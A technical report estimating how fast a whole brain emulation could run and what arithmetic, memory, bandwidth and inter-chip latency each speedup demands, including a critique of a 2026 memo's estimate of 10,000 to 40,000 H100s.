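# How fast a brain emulation could run, and what speed demands of its hardware

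## What it means to run an emulation faster or slower than a brain

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. To make one, researchers would have to map which neurons connect to which, work out how each neuron responds to its inputs, and run the result as a program. Chemistry limits the speed of a living brain, but an emulation's speed depends on the computer running it. The same model might take a minute to simulate one second of brain activity on one machine and a millisecond on another.

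Nobody has emulated a human brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reviewed work on five species and found no map of a human brain that shows individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. The largest piece of human tissue imaged in that detail measures about one cubic millimetre, and reviewers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Some programs simulate as many neurons as a human brain has, but their builders inferred the wiring from coarse scans and anatomical statistics, and mainly wanted to test whether a supercomputer could handle the load. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a real emulation "likely a few decades away".

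Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might reproduce the writer's style and opinions but would most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would contain the memory, or report that there was none. The distinction affects speed because a program that only has to match outputs can use any shortcut that works, while an emulation has to go through the brain's own sequence of states in small time steps.

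### Speedup, real-time factor and subjective time

The speedup of a run, S, is the biological time it covers divided by the wall-clock time it takes:

S = T_bio / T_wall

At S = 1 the model runs in real time, at the same speed as a living brain. At S = 10 it simulates ten seconds of brain activity in one second, and at S = 0.1 it takes ten seconds to simulate one.

Papers on neural simulation usually report the inverse of S, the real-time factor (RTF = T_wall / T_bio = 1/S), so a smaller number means a faster run. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, use "sub-realtime" for an RTF below 1, which means faster than the brain, although the word sounds like "slower". Their model of a small patch of cortex reached an RTF of 0.67 on a single machine, or S of about 1.5. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a human-scale network of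 86 billion simplified neurons that ran at an RTF between 65 and 119, depending on how often the neurons fired, or S between roughly 0.008 and 0.015.

Subjective time is time as the emulated person would count it, and S hours of it pass in each wall-clock hour. At S = 1,000, a subjective year takes a little under nine hours. At S = 0.01, a subjective hour takes just over four days. The term describes only how much biological time the model has covered and doesn't imply that an emulation would or wouldn't be conscious. The emulated person could not tell the speed by introspection, because the program computes the same states in the same order at any S, including whatever states make up a sense of time passing. Only contact with something outside the model could reveal the speed.

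### One simulation cycle

A human-scale model is far too large for one processor, so many processors divide the neurons among themselves and repeat a short routine called the simulation cycle. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes this routine. The cycle begins with an update, in which each processor advances its own neurons by one time step, commonly 0.1 ms of biological time. For a simple model neuron, this means adding the input due at that step to the cell's voltage, letting some of the voltage leak away, and checking whether the result has crossed a threshold. If it has, the neuron fires a spike, and the processor records which neuron fired.

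The processors then exchange spikes. They pack the identities of the neurons that fired into short lists and send the lists to one another. (Schöfmann and colleagues count the packing as a separate phase.) Each processor then delivers the spikes it has received by looking up the synapses that lead from each firing neuron to the neurons it simulates. Every synapse has a target, a weight and a delay, and the processor adds the weight to the target's input for the step at which the signal should arrive. The next cycle can start once every spike has been delivered.

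Processors can sometimes run several steps before exchanging spikes, because signals in the brain take time to travel. The shortest travel time between any two neurons in the model is the minimum delay. A spike cannot affect another neuron before that delay has passed, so each processor can work alone for that long. If the minimum delay were 1 ms and the step 0.1 ms, the processors could take ten steps per exchange. In the cortical model that Kurth and colleagues ran, both were 0.1 ms, so the processors had to exchange spikes after every step.

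Speed depends a good deal on the time step. SpiNNaker, a computer built for neural simulation, was designed around steps of 1 ms, and Schöfmann and colleagues note that it had to slow down twentyfold to run a standard benchmark at 0.1 ms.

That benchmark is the cortical microcircuit, a model by Potjans and Diesmann of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. It also shows how little of a network is active at any moment. Schöfmann and colleagues counted about 223 million spikes in 15 minutes of biological time, or about 25 neurons firing in an average 0.1 ms step. With 3,880 synapses per neuron, the spikes in one step reach about 96,000 synapses, or about one in 3,000.

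A clock-driven simulation updates every synapse at every step, while an event-driven one updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Many simulators combine the two, advancing all the neurons by the clock and handling the synapses by event, as in the cycle above. For a synapse that receives one spike per second, the event-driven method does one update where the clock-driven method does 10,000. The saving over a whole brain would be smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate it at a couple of orders of magnitude in one passage and a few in another, and they warn that managing events could cancel much of the saving in dense networks with high firing rates.

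### A worked example of human size

From here on, this report uses one example model to show what speed demands of hardware. The model has 86 billion neurons, 170 trillion synapses and a time step of 0.1 ms, so simulating one second of biological time takes 10,000 steps. The neuron count and time step come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who say clock-driven simulations update everything "typically every 0.1 milliseconds".

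The synapse count is much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and a firmer 164 trillion, plus or minus 17%, for the neocortex alone. They also describe a simulation of the human cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, with 5.4 trillion synapses. Together, the neocortex and cerebellum figures come to about 170 trillion. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives 180 to 320 trillion, so the example is on the low side. If the true count were 1,000 trillion, every figure that depends on it would be about six times larger.

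A bigger uncertainty is how much biological detail the model must include. It could represent each neuron as a single voltage with a leak, as five connected compartments with their own ion channels, or as hundreds of compartments. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 roadmap first laid out the field's options, estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. Finer detail may also require shorter time steps. A model that needed one-microsecond steps would go through a hundred times as many per biological second as the example does. A claimed speedup is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model it applies to.

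Zanichelli and colleagues estimate hardware for two levels of detail, and both leave out long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that are thought to underlie learning. A person emulated at either level could not form new memories, so a subjective year would be of little use to them, however quickly it passed.

### How the demands change with speed

For a given model, simulating one biological second takes a fixed amount of work. A machine running at speedup S simulates S biological seconds per wall-clock second, so it must perform S times as many operations per second as it would in real time. It also needs S times the memory bandwidth (the bytes moved per second between memory and processor) and must move S times as many bytes per second between processors. If each operation takes the same energy, power also rises by a factor of S. Event-driven methods reduce the work per biological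 second, but the work per wall-clock second still grows in proportion to S, because an emulation running twice as fast produces twice as many spikes per wall-clock second.

The memory needed to hold the emulation's state does not grow with S, because the model has the same neurons and synapses at every speed, and each has the same small number of stored values.

The wall-clock time allowed for each cycle shrinks as 1/S. If the minimum delay is d, the machine has d/S in which to update, exchange and deliver. With d at 0.1 ms, that is 0.1 ms in real time and 0.1 microseconds at S = 1,000. Latency, the delay before even the smallest message or memory read arrives, limits how short a cycle can be. Engineers can provide more operations or bytes per second by adding processors to a model of fixed size, which they call strong scaling. But extra processors do not shorten the time a message takes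 to travel between two of them, and may lengthen it if the machine spreads over more floor space.

### Average pace and deadlines

An RTF is an average over a whole run, so it cannot rule out that some cycles took much longer than others. Kurth and colleagues timed runs covering ten biological seconds, or 100,000 cycles of 100 microseconds each. An RTF of 0.67 means that a cycle took 67 microseconds to compute on average. The RTF would be the same if one cycle in every hundred took a millisecond, ten times the biological time it covered, and the other 99 took about 58 microseconds each. Nothing suggests that their run was so uneven.

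Whether uneven speed matters depends on what the emulation is connected to. An emulation in a simulated environment on the same computer would not notice a late cycle, because its surroundings would pause too. If it controlled a robot, the delay could matter, because the physical world keeps moving while the computer catches up. Kurth and colleagues similarly write that robotics and other closed loops with the outside world need real time, whereas research on learning and development, which unfold over hours and days, benefits from running faster than real time.

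Few outside systems would need every cycle to finish on time. If a robot's controller can tolerate a delay of 20 ms, a slow cycle does no harm as long as the next few make up the lost time. So the deadline may apply to a batch of cycles, in which case keeping pace on average is necessary but not sufficient, because each batch must also finish on time.

### A faster emulation or more copies

An owner of more hardware could also use it to run copies. Ten copies at S = 1 and one emulation at S = 10 both produce 240 subjective hours a day, but the single emulation finishes sooner when each thought depends on the one before. If a problem takes 240 subjective hours of such reasoning, the fast emulation solves it in a day. The ten copies need ten days, because only one of them can usefully work on it at a time. Counting only total hours of thought misses this difference.

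Most work falls somewhere between a strict chain and a pile of separate jobs. If a fraction p of a task of T subjective hours can be divided freely among N copies, each running at speedup S, the wall-clock time is

T_wall = (T / S) × [(1 − p) + p / N]

Computer engineers call the bracketed part Amdahl's law. If half of the 240 hours of work can be divided, ten copies at S = 1 take 132 hours, and adding more copies can't bring the time below 120. Raising S shortens both the divisible and the indivisible part. The formula underestimates how long multiple copies would take, because it leaves out the time they would spend explaining their results to one another.

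The hardware requirements also differ. In the table, R is the number of operations per second, B the bytes moved per second and M the stored state of one emulation running in real time, and d is the minimum delay.

| | One emulation at speedup S | N copies at S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective hours per wall-clock hour | S | N |
| Wall-clock time for a chain of T subjective hours | T / S | T |
| Operations per second | S × R | N × R |
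| Bytes moved per second | S × B | N × B |
| Stored state | M | up to N × M |
| Wall-clock time allowed per cycle | d / S | d |

The memory figure for copies is an upper limit because they start out identical and could in principle share one stored set of connections for as long as their synapses stay the same. Copies that learn will diverge, and each will then need its own set. Although copies need more memory than a single fast emulation, they are much easier to accommodate. They don't exchange spikes with one another, so they can run on separate machines, even in separate buildings, whereas all the processors of a single fast emulation must exchange spikes within a cycle that gets shorter as S rises.

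## Arithmetic and memory at a given speed

Running an emulation faster proportionally increases the arithmetic and memory traffic it needs per second, but not the storage. Published figures allow a rough estimate of all three for the example model. Dividing each by what one chip provides gives three chip counts, and the machine needs at least as many chips as the largest.

The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) sold mainly for AI work. It holds 80 GB of memory, reads that memory at about 3 terabytes per second, and performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second.

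### Arithmetic

Engineers measure arithmetic speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing requirements of two scenarios. The more detailed one, which they call "moderately complex", gives each neuron five compartments governed by Hodgkin-Huxley equations. These equations track how ion channels open and close. Each synapse follows the Tsodyks-Markram model, which gives it a pool of resources that runs down as the synapse is used and recovers when it rests.

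*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong, takes the cost of each element from the *Data Repository* that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026) published with their report. A neuron costs 3.45 million FLOP/s in real time and a synapse 80,000. Over the whole brain this gives:

neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8.0 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

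The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. Each synapse needs only 8 operations per 0.1 ms step, compared with 345 for each neuron, but there are roughly 2,000 synapses per neuron. Counting only arithmetic, the example would need about 209,000 H100s at S = 1 and 2.1 million at S = 10.

The total agrees with the "~10 EFLOP/s" (about 10^19 FLOP/s) given on the website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The neuron figure also looks reasonable. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that a single Hodgkin-Huxley neuron needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s, so five compartments might need 6 million, which would raise the total by less than 2%. The synapse figure accounts for nearly all of the total but has less support. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that researchers have studied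 the computation needed for synapse models far less than that for neuron models. If a synapse needed 16 operations per step instead of 8, the total would almost double.

An emulation's speed also depends on which of a chip's operations it can use. Zanichelli and colleagues thought a human emulation might run on a cluster like xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100s had a theoretical peak above 100 exaFLOP/s (10^20 FLOP/s). That peak comes from tensor cores, circuits built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. The memo argues that a brain simulation can't use them because its connections are sparse and irregular. Without tensor cores, the same chips supply 6.7 exaFLOP/s, which would run the example at just under half of real-time speed. Half-precision numbers, which take 16 bits instead of 32, would roughly double that.

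### Memory capacity

The memo's estimate is 16 bytes per synapse, enough for three 32-bit numbers and a 32-bit address. That comes to 2.7 petabytes (PB) for 170 trillion synapses, or the memory of 34,000 H100s. The chip count is the same at S = 10. Neurons add only about 7 terabytes for the whole brain, since each has five compartments with four 32-bit variables per compartment, or 80 bytes in total.

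Working simulators suggest that 16 bytes per synapse is about right, though they differ in what they store. Schöfmann and colleagues fit each synapse of the cortical microcircuit into 7 bytes: four for the weight, one for the delay and two for the target. At that size the whole brain would take 1.2 PB. But their synapses have fixed strengths, with no short-term depletion, and a simulator also needs lookup tables and buffers for incoming spikes. Their model needed at least four chips with about 3.8 GB of memory in total, or 12.5 bytes for each of its 300 million synapses.

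Golosio, Villamar and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices*, store more per connection, including the source, target, receptor, weight, delay and a group number for the synapse type. A four-byte address can't hold all of that for a whole brain, but it may not need to if the synapse sits on the same chip as its target. If that chip holds about 4 million neurons, 23 bits identify the target and the remaining 9 can encode delays of up to 51 ms.

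Long-term plasticity requires storing more values, such as traces of recent activity. By the memo's estimate, these would double the record to 32 bytes and the total to about 5 PB. The total therefore ranges from roughly 1 to 5 PB, depending on how much the synapses have to store.

### Memory traffic and the sweep bound

With 16 bytes per synapse and 10,000 steps per biological second, a clock-driven version of the example has to read

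1.7 × 10^14 × 16 × 10^4 ≈ 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second,

or 27 exabytes per second in real time. At 3 terabytes per second each, that would take about 9 million H100s, more than 40 times the number needed for the arithmetic. At S = 10 it would take 91 million. Writing the updated values back would add about as much traffic again.

The same limit is easier to see from inside a single chip. Let m be the amount of data the chip holds, b the rate at which it can read that data, and Δt the time step. One complete sweep through the data takes m / b. Since the simulation needs a sweep per step, its speed can't exceed

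S_max = Δt × b / m

For a full H100, m / b is 80 GB divided by 3 terabytes per second, or about 27 ms. Each step covers 0.1 ms of biological time, so a clock-driven emulation that fills its chips runs at least 270 times slower than real time, however fast the processors calculate.

This bound doesn't depend on the size of the brain or the number of bytes per synapse, so a mouse brain that filled a smaller set of H100s would be just as slow. Adding chips speeds up the emulation because each chip then holds less. For the emulation to run in real time, each chip could hold at most 300 MB, less than half a percent of its capacity, which is why it would need 9 million chips. At S = 10, the limit falls to 30 MB per chip.

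The memo's estimate of 400,000 to 1,000,000 chips for a clock-driven emulation includes a tenfold reduction for locality, the reuse of data already close to the processor. An ordinary cache would not provide this reduction, because a sweep touches each synapse once per step, and the cache has discarded the synapse by the time the program returns to it. A longer minimum delay could provide it in principle. If no signal arrived in less than 1 ms, a processor could load a synapse once and advance it ten steps before writing it back. The cortical microcircuit's minimum delay of 0.1 ms is too short for this.

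Better hardware will probably relax this limit more slowly than the others. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has improved about threefold every two years but memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold, a gap known as the memory wall. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows 243-fold in a decade and bandwidth about 10-fold. Closing a 270-fold gap in bandwidth would take about 24 years, or longer if the memory to be swept also kept growing. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a GPU platform for simulating up to 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It also identifies memory size, memory bandwidth and communication bandwidth as the bottleneck, rather than computation.

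### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

Event-driven updating avoids nearly all of the clock-driven traffic, because between spikes a synapse only drifts back towards its resting state. In the Tsodyks-Markram model this drift is exponential, so the program doesn't need to update the synapse until a spike arrives. It then calculates the synapse's exact state from the elapsed time and applies the effect of the spike.

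The program has to quickly find the synapses where a spike is due. Before the simulation starts, Golosio and colleagues sort all connections by source neuron and then by delay, and group those that share both. When a neuron fires, the program adds the spike to that neuron's queue and increases the spike's age by one unit per step. Once the age matches the delay of the first group, the GPU assigns one thread to each connection in that group, and the threads deliver the spike in parallel. The same happens when the spike reaches the next group's delay, so the program doesn't access connections that have no spike due.

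Each event-driven update takes more operations than a clock-driven one. No published count of these operations was found, so the memo lists them: 75 for three exponential decays, and about 18 for the effect of the spike, the delivery of current and some bookkeeping. If the total is rounded up to 100, a synapse that receives one spike per second needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, or 800 times less. At three spikes per second, it needs about 270 times less.

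For the whole model the saving is much smaller. At one spike per second, the computation for synapses falls from 1.4 × 10^19 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously and still need an update at every step, which takes 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The total therefore falls to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a 44-fold reduction. After allowing for the overhead of managing events and passing spikes between chips, the memo's estimate is a gain of 10 to 50 times. The lower end seems safer, since the published benchmarks behind the estimate cover only single GPUs.

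In an event-driven emulation, neurons account for about 95% of the arithmetic, so the choice of neuron model changes the total by a much larger fraction than in a clock-driven one. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest common type, needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, against 3,450 for the five-compartment neuron. Switching to the simpler neuron would cut the total by 2% in a clock-driven emulation and by more than 90% in an event-driven one. Replacing the five-compartment figure with the estimate of 6 million FLOP/s per neuron would raise the event-driven total by two thirds but have a negligible effect on the clock-driven total.

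Event-driven updating cuts traffic even more than arithmetic. If handling one spike at one synapse means moving 64 bytes in and out of memory, as the memo's author assumes, then the example at one spike per second moves

1.7 × 10^14 × 1 × 64 ≈ 1.1 × 10^16 bytes per second,

or 11 PB per second, about 2,500 times less than clock-driven reading.

These bytes are harder to move than those read in a sweep. A sweep reads memory in order, which suits a GPU, but delivering spikes requires reading small records scattered across memory. The chip fetches data in blocks and may discard much of each one. Golosio and colleagues reduce this waste by storing a neuron's connections side by side, which works best when many of them are on the same chip. With 2,000 synapses per neuron and 20,000 chips, randomly placed connections would leave most chips with none from a given neuron and the rest with one or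 two. Schöfmann and colleagues note that when connections are spread this thinly, spike delivery is the phase that suffers most from scattered memory access. Real brains have many short-range connections, so placing neighbouring neurons on the same chip should help. The memo's author assumes, without citing a source, that scattered access achieves 10 to 30% of peak bandwidth.

The table gives the resulting chip counts. The event-driven figures assume one spike per second, and the last row assumes that 10 to 30% of bandwidth is usable.

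| | Needed at S = 1 | H100s at S = 1 | H100s at S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, clock-driven | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 209,000 | 2.1 million |
| Arithmetic, event-driven | 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 4,800 | 48,000 |
| Capacity, either method | 2.7 PB | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Synapse traffic, clock-driven | 27 EB/s | 9 million | 91 million |
| Synapse traffic, event-driven | 11 PB/s | 12,000 to 36,000 | 120,000 to 360,000 |

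In real time, an emulation needs about as many chips for memory capacity as for event-driven traffic. At S = 10, traffic determines the number of chips, because it is ten times greater while the capacity needed is unchanged.

### The argument for a fleet of 10,000 to 40,000 chips

The memo concludes that memory capacity alone determines the size of the machine, and that one real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. The estimate starts from a model with long-term plasticity, which roughly doubles the arithmetic to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s and the storage to 5 PB. Event-driven updating and half-precision numbers then reduce the arithmetic to about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which the memo equates with 5,000 chips. Half precision reduces the storage only to about 3.5 PB, which takes some 40,000 chips to hold. By the memo's analysis, bandwidth no longer matters, so most of the chips' processing power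 would be there only because it comes attached to memory.

The smaller fleets depend on pruning, or deleting the weakest synapses. Synaptic strengths vary widely, and the memo's author suggests that an emulation might do without the weakest 50 to 90%. The central estimate of 20,000 chips assumes that pruning reduces storage to about 2 PB, and the low estimate of 10,000 assumes 1 PB. The author acknowledges that nobody has validated such pruning in a biophysical brain simulation. Even so, the main text quotes the full range and adds that pruning could lower the number further, although the central and low estimates in the appendix already assume it.

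The appendices need this kind of checking because the author says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly wrote them, and calls the estimates rough. Zanichelli and colleagues also used language models to draft text and extract data from papers, and say that they reviewed all of the output. The comparisons above suggest that the main inputs hold up reasonably well against other sources, but some of the steps between them do not hold up.

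In one such step, the memo seems to count the doubling from half precision twice. Dividing 3 × 10^19 by the central event-driven gain of about 25 gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the quoted 6 × 10^17 must already include the doubling. Getting 5,000 chips from that figure requires dividing by the H100's half-precision rate, which includes the doubling again. Counted once, the arithmetic needs about 9,000 chips. Memory capacity needs 20,000, so it would still determine the number of chips in real time, but arithmetic would need just as many at a speedup of only about 2.2.

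The central case of 2 PB needs 25,000 H100s rather than 20,000, which hold only 1.6 PB. If the plasticity variables have to stay at 32 bits, the unpruned model grows to 4.5 PB and needs about 56,000.

### Whether that fleet could keep up

Bandwidth is the more serious problem. At 3 TB per second each, 20,000 chips have a combined peak of 60 PB per second. If 10 to 30% of that is usable for scattered access, the chips can move 6 to 18 PB per second. Running the unpruned example in real time at one spike per second takes 11 PB per second, so the maximum speed is about 0.5 to 1.7 times real time.

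So the memo's own figures leave it unclear whether the central fleet could reach real time at all. They are hard to reconcile with the author's claim, based on the deadline for each step, that an emulation could run at up to about five times real time. That speed would require 54 PB per second, or 90% of the fleet's peak, from the kind of access that the author expects to reach at most a third of peak. The appendix sets bandwidth aside because effective demand, at tens of petabytes per second and perhaps a hundred, falls "well below" the level at which it would determine the number of chips. But meeting that demand would take 12,000 to 36,000 chips, which is about the size of the fleet.

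Half precision shrinks a record with plasticity from 32 bytes to about 21. If memory traffic fell in the same proportion, the range would rise to roughly 0.9 to 2.6. This gain may not occur, because a chip that fetches memory in fixed blocks saves little by needing fewer bytes from each block.

The estimate also leaves out the neurons. Their state takes up a tiny share of storage, but the program has to read and write all of it at every step. With 20,000 chips, each chip holds 4.3 million neurons, or about 340 MB of state at 80 bytes per neuron, which is too much for its cache. Reading that state takes about 115 microseconds, already longer than the 100-microsecond step, and writing it back takes as long again. The memo's 11 microseconds per step for updating the neurons covers only the arithmetic. At half precision, reading and writing together would take about 115 microseconds, so neuron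 traffic alone would keep the emulation slightly slower than real time.

This is a smaller version of the sweep bound, and a longer minimum delay would relax it in the same way. If the processors could advance each neuron ten steps per read, neuron traffic would fall tenfold and synapses would again be the main constraint. If the model must exchange spikes every 0.1 ms, as the cortical microcircuit does, neuron and synapse traffic add up. The fleet then runs at roughly a third to a half of real time, assuming half-precision neurons and one spike per second.

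### Pruning, firing rates and memory close to the processor

Deleting half the synapses halves the number of events, so a fleet of fixed size can run twice as fast. A higher firing rate increases the number of events and so lowers the speed. The figure of one spike per second is at the low end of the memo's range of 1 to 5 for cortical neurons, and its author elsewhere uses 3 as a more conservative average for the whole brain. In Schöfmann and colleagues' benchmark, neurons fired 3.2 times per second. The table shows the maximum speedup that synapse traffic would allow with 20,000 H100s and 10 to 30% of bandwidth usable.

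| Synapses kept | 1 spike per second | 3.2 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Half | 1.1 to 3.3 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| One tenth | 5.5 to 17 | 1.7 to 5.2 |

The top row is hypothetical, since the unpruned model would not fit on 20,000 of these chips. Reaching S = 5 at one spike per second would require deleting between two thirds and nine tenths of the synapses while keeping all 20,000 chips. Using pruning to buy fewer chips would lose the benefit, because removing chips also removes bandwidth. With 10,000 chips and 1 PB of synapses, the memo's cheapest case, the range returns to about 1 to 3.

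Estimates based on an average firing rate may also be too optimistic. All the chips have to finish a step before any can go far beyond it, so the busiest chip limits the speed of the whole machine. Random variation matters little, since a chip with several billion synapses handles hundreds of thousands of events per step and the fluctuations largely cancel out. Differences between brain regions matter more. If one region fires three times as often as the average, the chips holding it have three times the traffic, unless the designers spread its neurons across the machine and give up the advantage of keeping neighbours together.

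The bound is different for chips that keep memory beside each core. The Graphcore processors that Schöfmann and colleagues used have 1,472 cores, each with 624 KiB of its own memory. A read takes six clock cycles wherever the data lie in that memory, so scattered reads are almost as fast as sequential ones. The memory is 64 bits wide and the chip runs at 1.85 GHz, so a core reading eight bytes per cycle could read all of its memory in about 43 microseconds, compared with 27 milliseconds for an H100. If memory traffic were the only limit, even a clock-driven emulation could run at about twice real time on chips whose memory is full. Event-driven updating has helped hardware of this kind run the cortical microcircuit 22.7 times faster than the brain.

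But each Graphcore chip holds less than 1 GB, and four of them were just enough for 300 million synapses. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would need about 2.3 million chips. Each chip would hold only about 38,000 neurons, and almost every spike would have to travel to other chips to reach all of its targets. Machines built for neural simulation have a similar limit. Intel's Hala Point, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, holds 128 billion synapses, so a human brain would take about 1,300 of them.

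## Communication delay and the deadline for each step

Adding chips reduces each chip's work per step, but it cannot speed up an emulation indefinitely. A neuron's activity depends on the spikes that reached it earlier, so a machine cannot compute all 10,000 steps of a biological second at the same time. It can only divide the work within intervals of biological time equal to the minimum delay, and the processors must exchange spikes after each interval.

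### How long a cycle can last

A cycle has to finish within the minimum delay d divided by the speedup:

T_cycle = d / S

With a minimum delay of 0.1 ms, as in the cortical microcircuit, this gives:

| Speedup | Wall-clock time per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds |
| 100 | 1 microsecond |
| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds |

Sending even a tiny message takes up a noticeable part of that time. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each node is a separate computer, and a message took 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop between nodes. SpiNNaker passes spikes through routers built into its chips. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) puts the delay at 500 nanoseconds per router,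 plus 900 nanoseconds for each link between circuit boards.

The table compares these delays with the time for a memory read on a Graphcore chip and with the complete cycle times that Schöfmann and colleagues achieved on such chips. The last column gives the speedup at which each would take up a whole cycle by itself, assuming a minimum delay of 0.1 ms.

| Operation | Time | Speedup at which it fills the cycle |
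|---|---|---|
| Read from a Graphcore core's own memory | 3 nanoseconds | 31,000 |
| Pass through one SpiNNaker router | 500 nanoseconds | 200 |
| Cross one SpiNNaker board-to-board link | 900 nanoseconds | 111 |
| One hop between LineShine nodes | 1.07 microseconds | 93 |
| Whole cycle of the microcircuit, four Graphcore chips | 4.4 microseconds | 22.7 |
| Whole cycle of the microcircuit, eight Graphcore chips | 6.4 microseconds | 15.6 |

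A hop reaches only one other node, but a spike may have targets on thousands. Programs usually handle this with a collective operation, in which all the processors exchange data together. Suppose each processor swaps data with one partner per round and passes on everything it has received so far. The number of processors that share the same data then doubles every round, so 20,000 processors need 15 rounds. At 1.07 microseconds per round, the exchange takes 16 microseconds, so S can't exceed about 6 even if computing takes no time.

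Contacting more partners per round reduces the number of rounds. If the 20,000 processors form a cube with 27 on a side, each can send to the other 26 in its row, then to those in its column, then to those along the third axis. Three rounds take at least 3.2 microseconds, which raises the ceiling to about 31. But each processor now sends 78 messages instead of 15, and sending them takes time too. Feng and colleagues compared virtual layouts of this kind with two, three and four dimensions, along with a different design called Dragonfly. The three-dimensional versions best balanced the number of hops against the traffic on each, and performed 10 to 94% better than the others.

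### Where extra processors stop helping

A simple model of the cycle has three terms. Let W be the total computing time per cycle, in chip-seconds, and P the number of chips. L(P) is the time the exchange takes, and I(P) is the time that the chips spend waiting for the slowest of them. Then

T_cycle = W / P + L(P) + I(P) and S = d / T_cycle

Adding chips shrinks only the first term. The other two stay the same or grow.

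The 2026 memo on emulation and AI estimates that each of 20,000 chips takes 11 microseconds per step to update its neurons, so W is 0.22 chip-seconds. The speeds in the next table are based on that figure and LineShine's hop time. They are all optimistic because they leave out waiting and memory traffic. The last column also leaves out the time needed to send the extra messages of a three-round exchange.

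| Chips | Arithmetic per cycle | Speedup, doubling exchange | Speedup, three-round exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 11 microseconds | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| 40,000 | 5.5 microseconds | 4.4 | 11 |
| 80,000 | 2.8 microseconds | 4.8 | 17 |
| 160,000 | 1.4 microseconds | 4.9 | 22 |
| 640,000 | 0.3 microseconds | 4.6 | 28 |

With the doubling exchange, speed has nearly levelled off by 80,000 chips and peaks at about 140,000. Beyond that, each added chip slows the emulation because the extra rounds add more time than dividing the work saves. The three-round column keeps rising only because of the assumption that messages are free. With 640,000 chips, each chip would have to contact about 255 others per cycle.

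A machine can also compute and communicate at the same time, so that the two together take only as long as the longer one. Within a single cycle, this can at most double the speed, because the longer activity accounts for at least half of their combined time.

Measured runs show both the flattening and the downturn. When Schöfmann and colleagues moved the microcircuit from four chips to eight, its top speed fell from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time. Halving the neuron update time saved little because it was already the smallest part of the cycle, and the spikes had farther to travel. The microcircuit is a very small model, and Schöfmann and colleagues expect larger or more demanding models to gain from additional chips.

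Feng and colleagues found the flattening at nearly human scale. They started by running half of their brain model on 2,304 nodes. Four times as many nodes made it 3.7 times faster, but eight times as many made it only 5.7 times faster, so the last doubling increased the speed by about 50%. By then, computing took too little time for the communication to finish in the background. The whole-brain model still scaled at 94% efficiency up to 18,432 nodes, where each node held 4.7 million neurons, compared with 2.3 million for the half brain on the same number of nodes. If the whole brain scales the same way, doubling its nodes again would probably produce a similar loss. These percentages compare the program's speed with its own speed on fewer nodes, so even a slow simulation can scale well.

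Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019), in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, predicted the same pattern by calculation. They studied three published models: one of simple point neurons, one of point neurons with more realistic synapses, and one of neurons with detailed branching shapes. They predicted runtimes by combining a standard description of how a processor moves and computes data with one of how a network carries messages, and checked the results against benchmarks. For all three models, adding processors to a simulated network of fixed size helped up to a threshold, beyond which it helped less and could slow the simulation. Latency always became the main limit on large clusters.

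Their results also show that the neuron model's level of detail affects speed less as the machine grows. On ten processors, a large network of the simplest neurons ran about 10,000 times faster than a large network of detailed ones. On the largest clusters it ran only about 100 times faster, because both kinds of network spent much of each cycle on the same exchange. A simpler neuron model would therefore greatly reduce the hardware an emulation needs, but would raise its top speed by a smaller factor.

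Before the curve flattens, speed can also rise faster than the number of processors, because each processor's share of the model may become small enough to fit in its cache. Cremonesi and Schürmann predicted that a simulation of the simplest neurons would run 34 times as fast with its data in the smallest and fastest cache as with its data in main memory. For the detailed neurons, the gain was only 2.4-fold.

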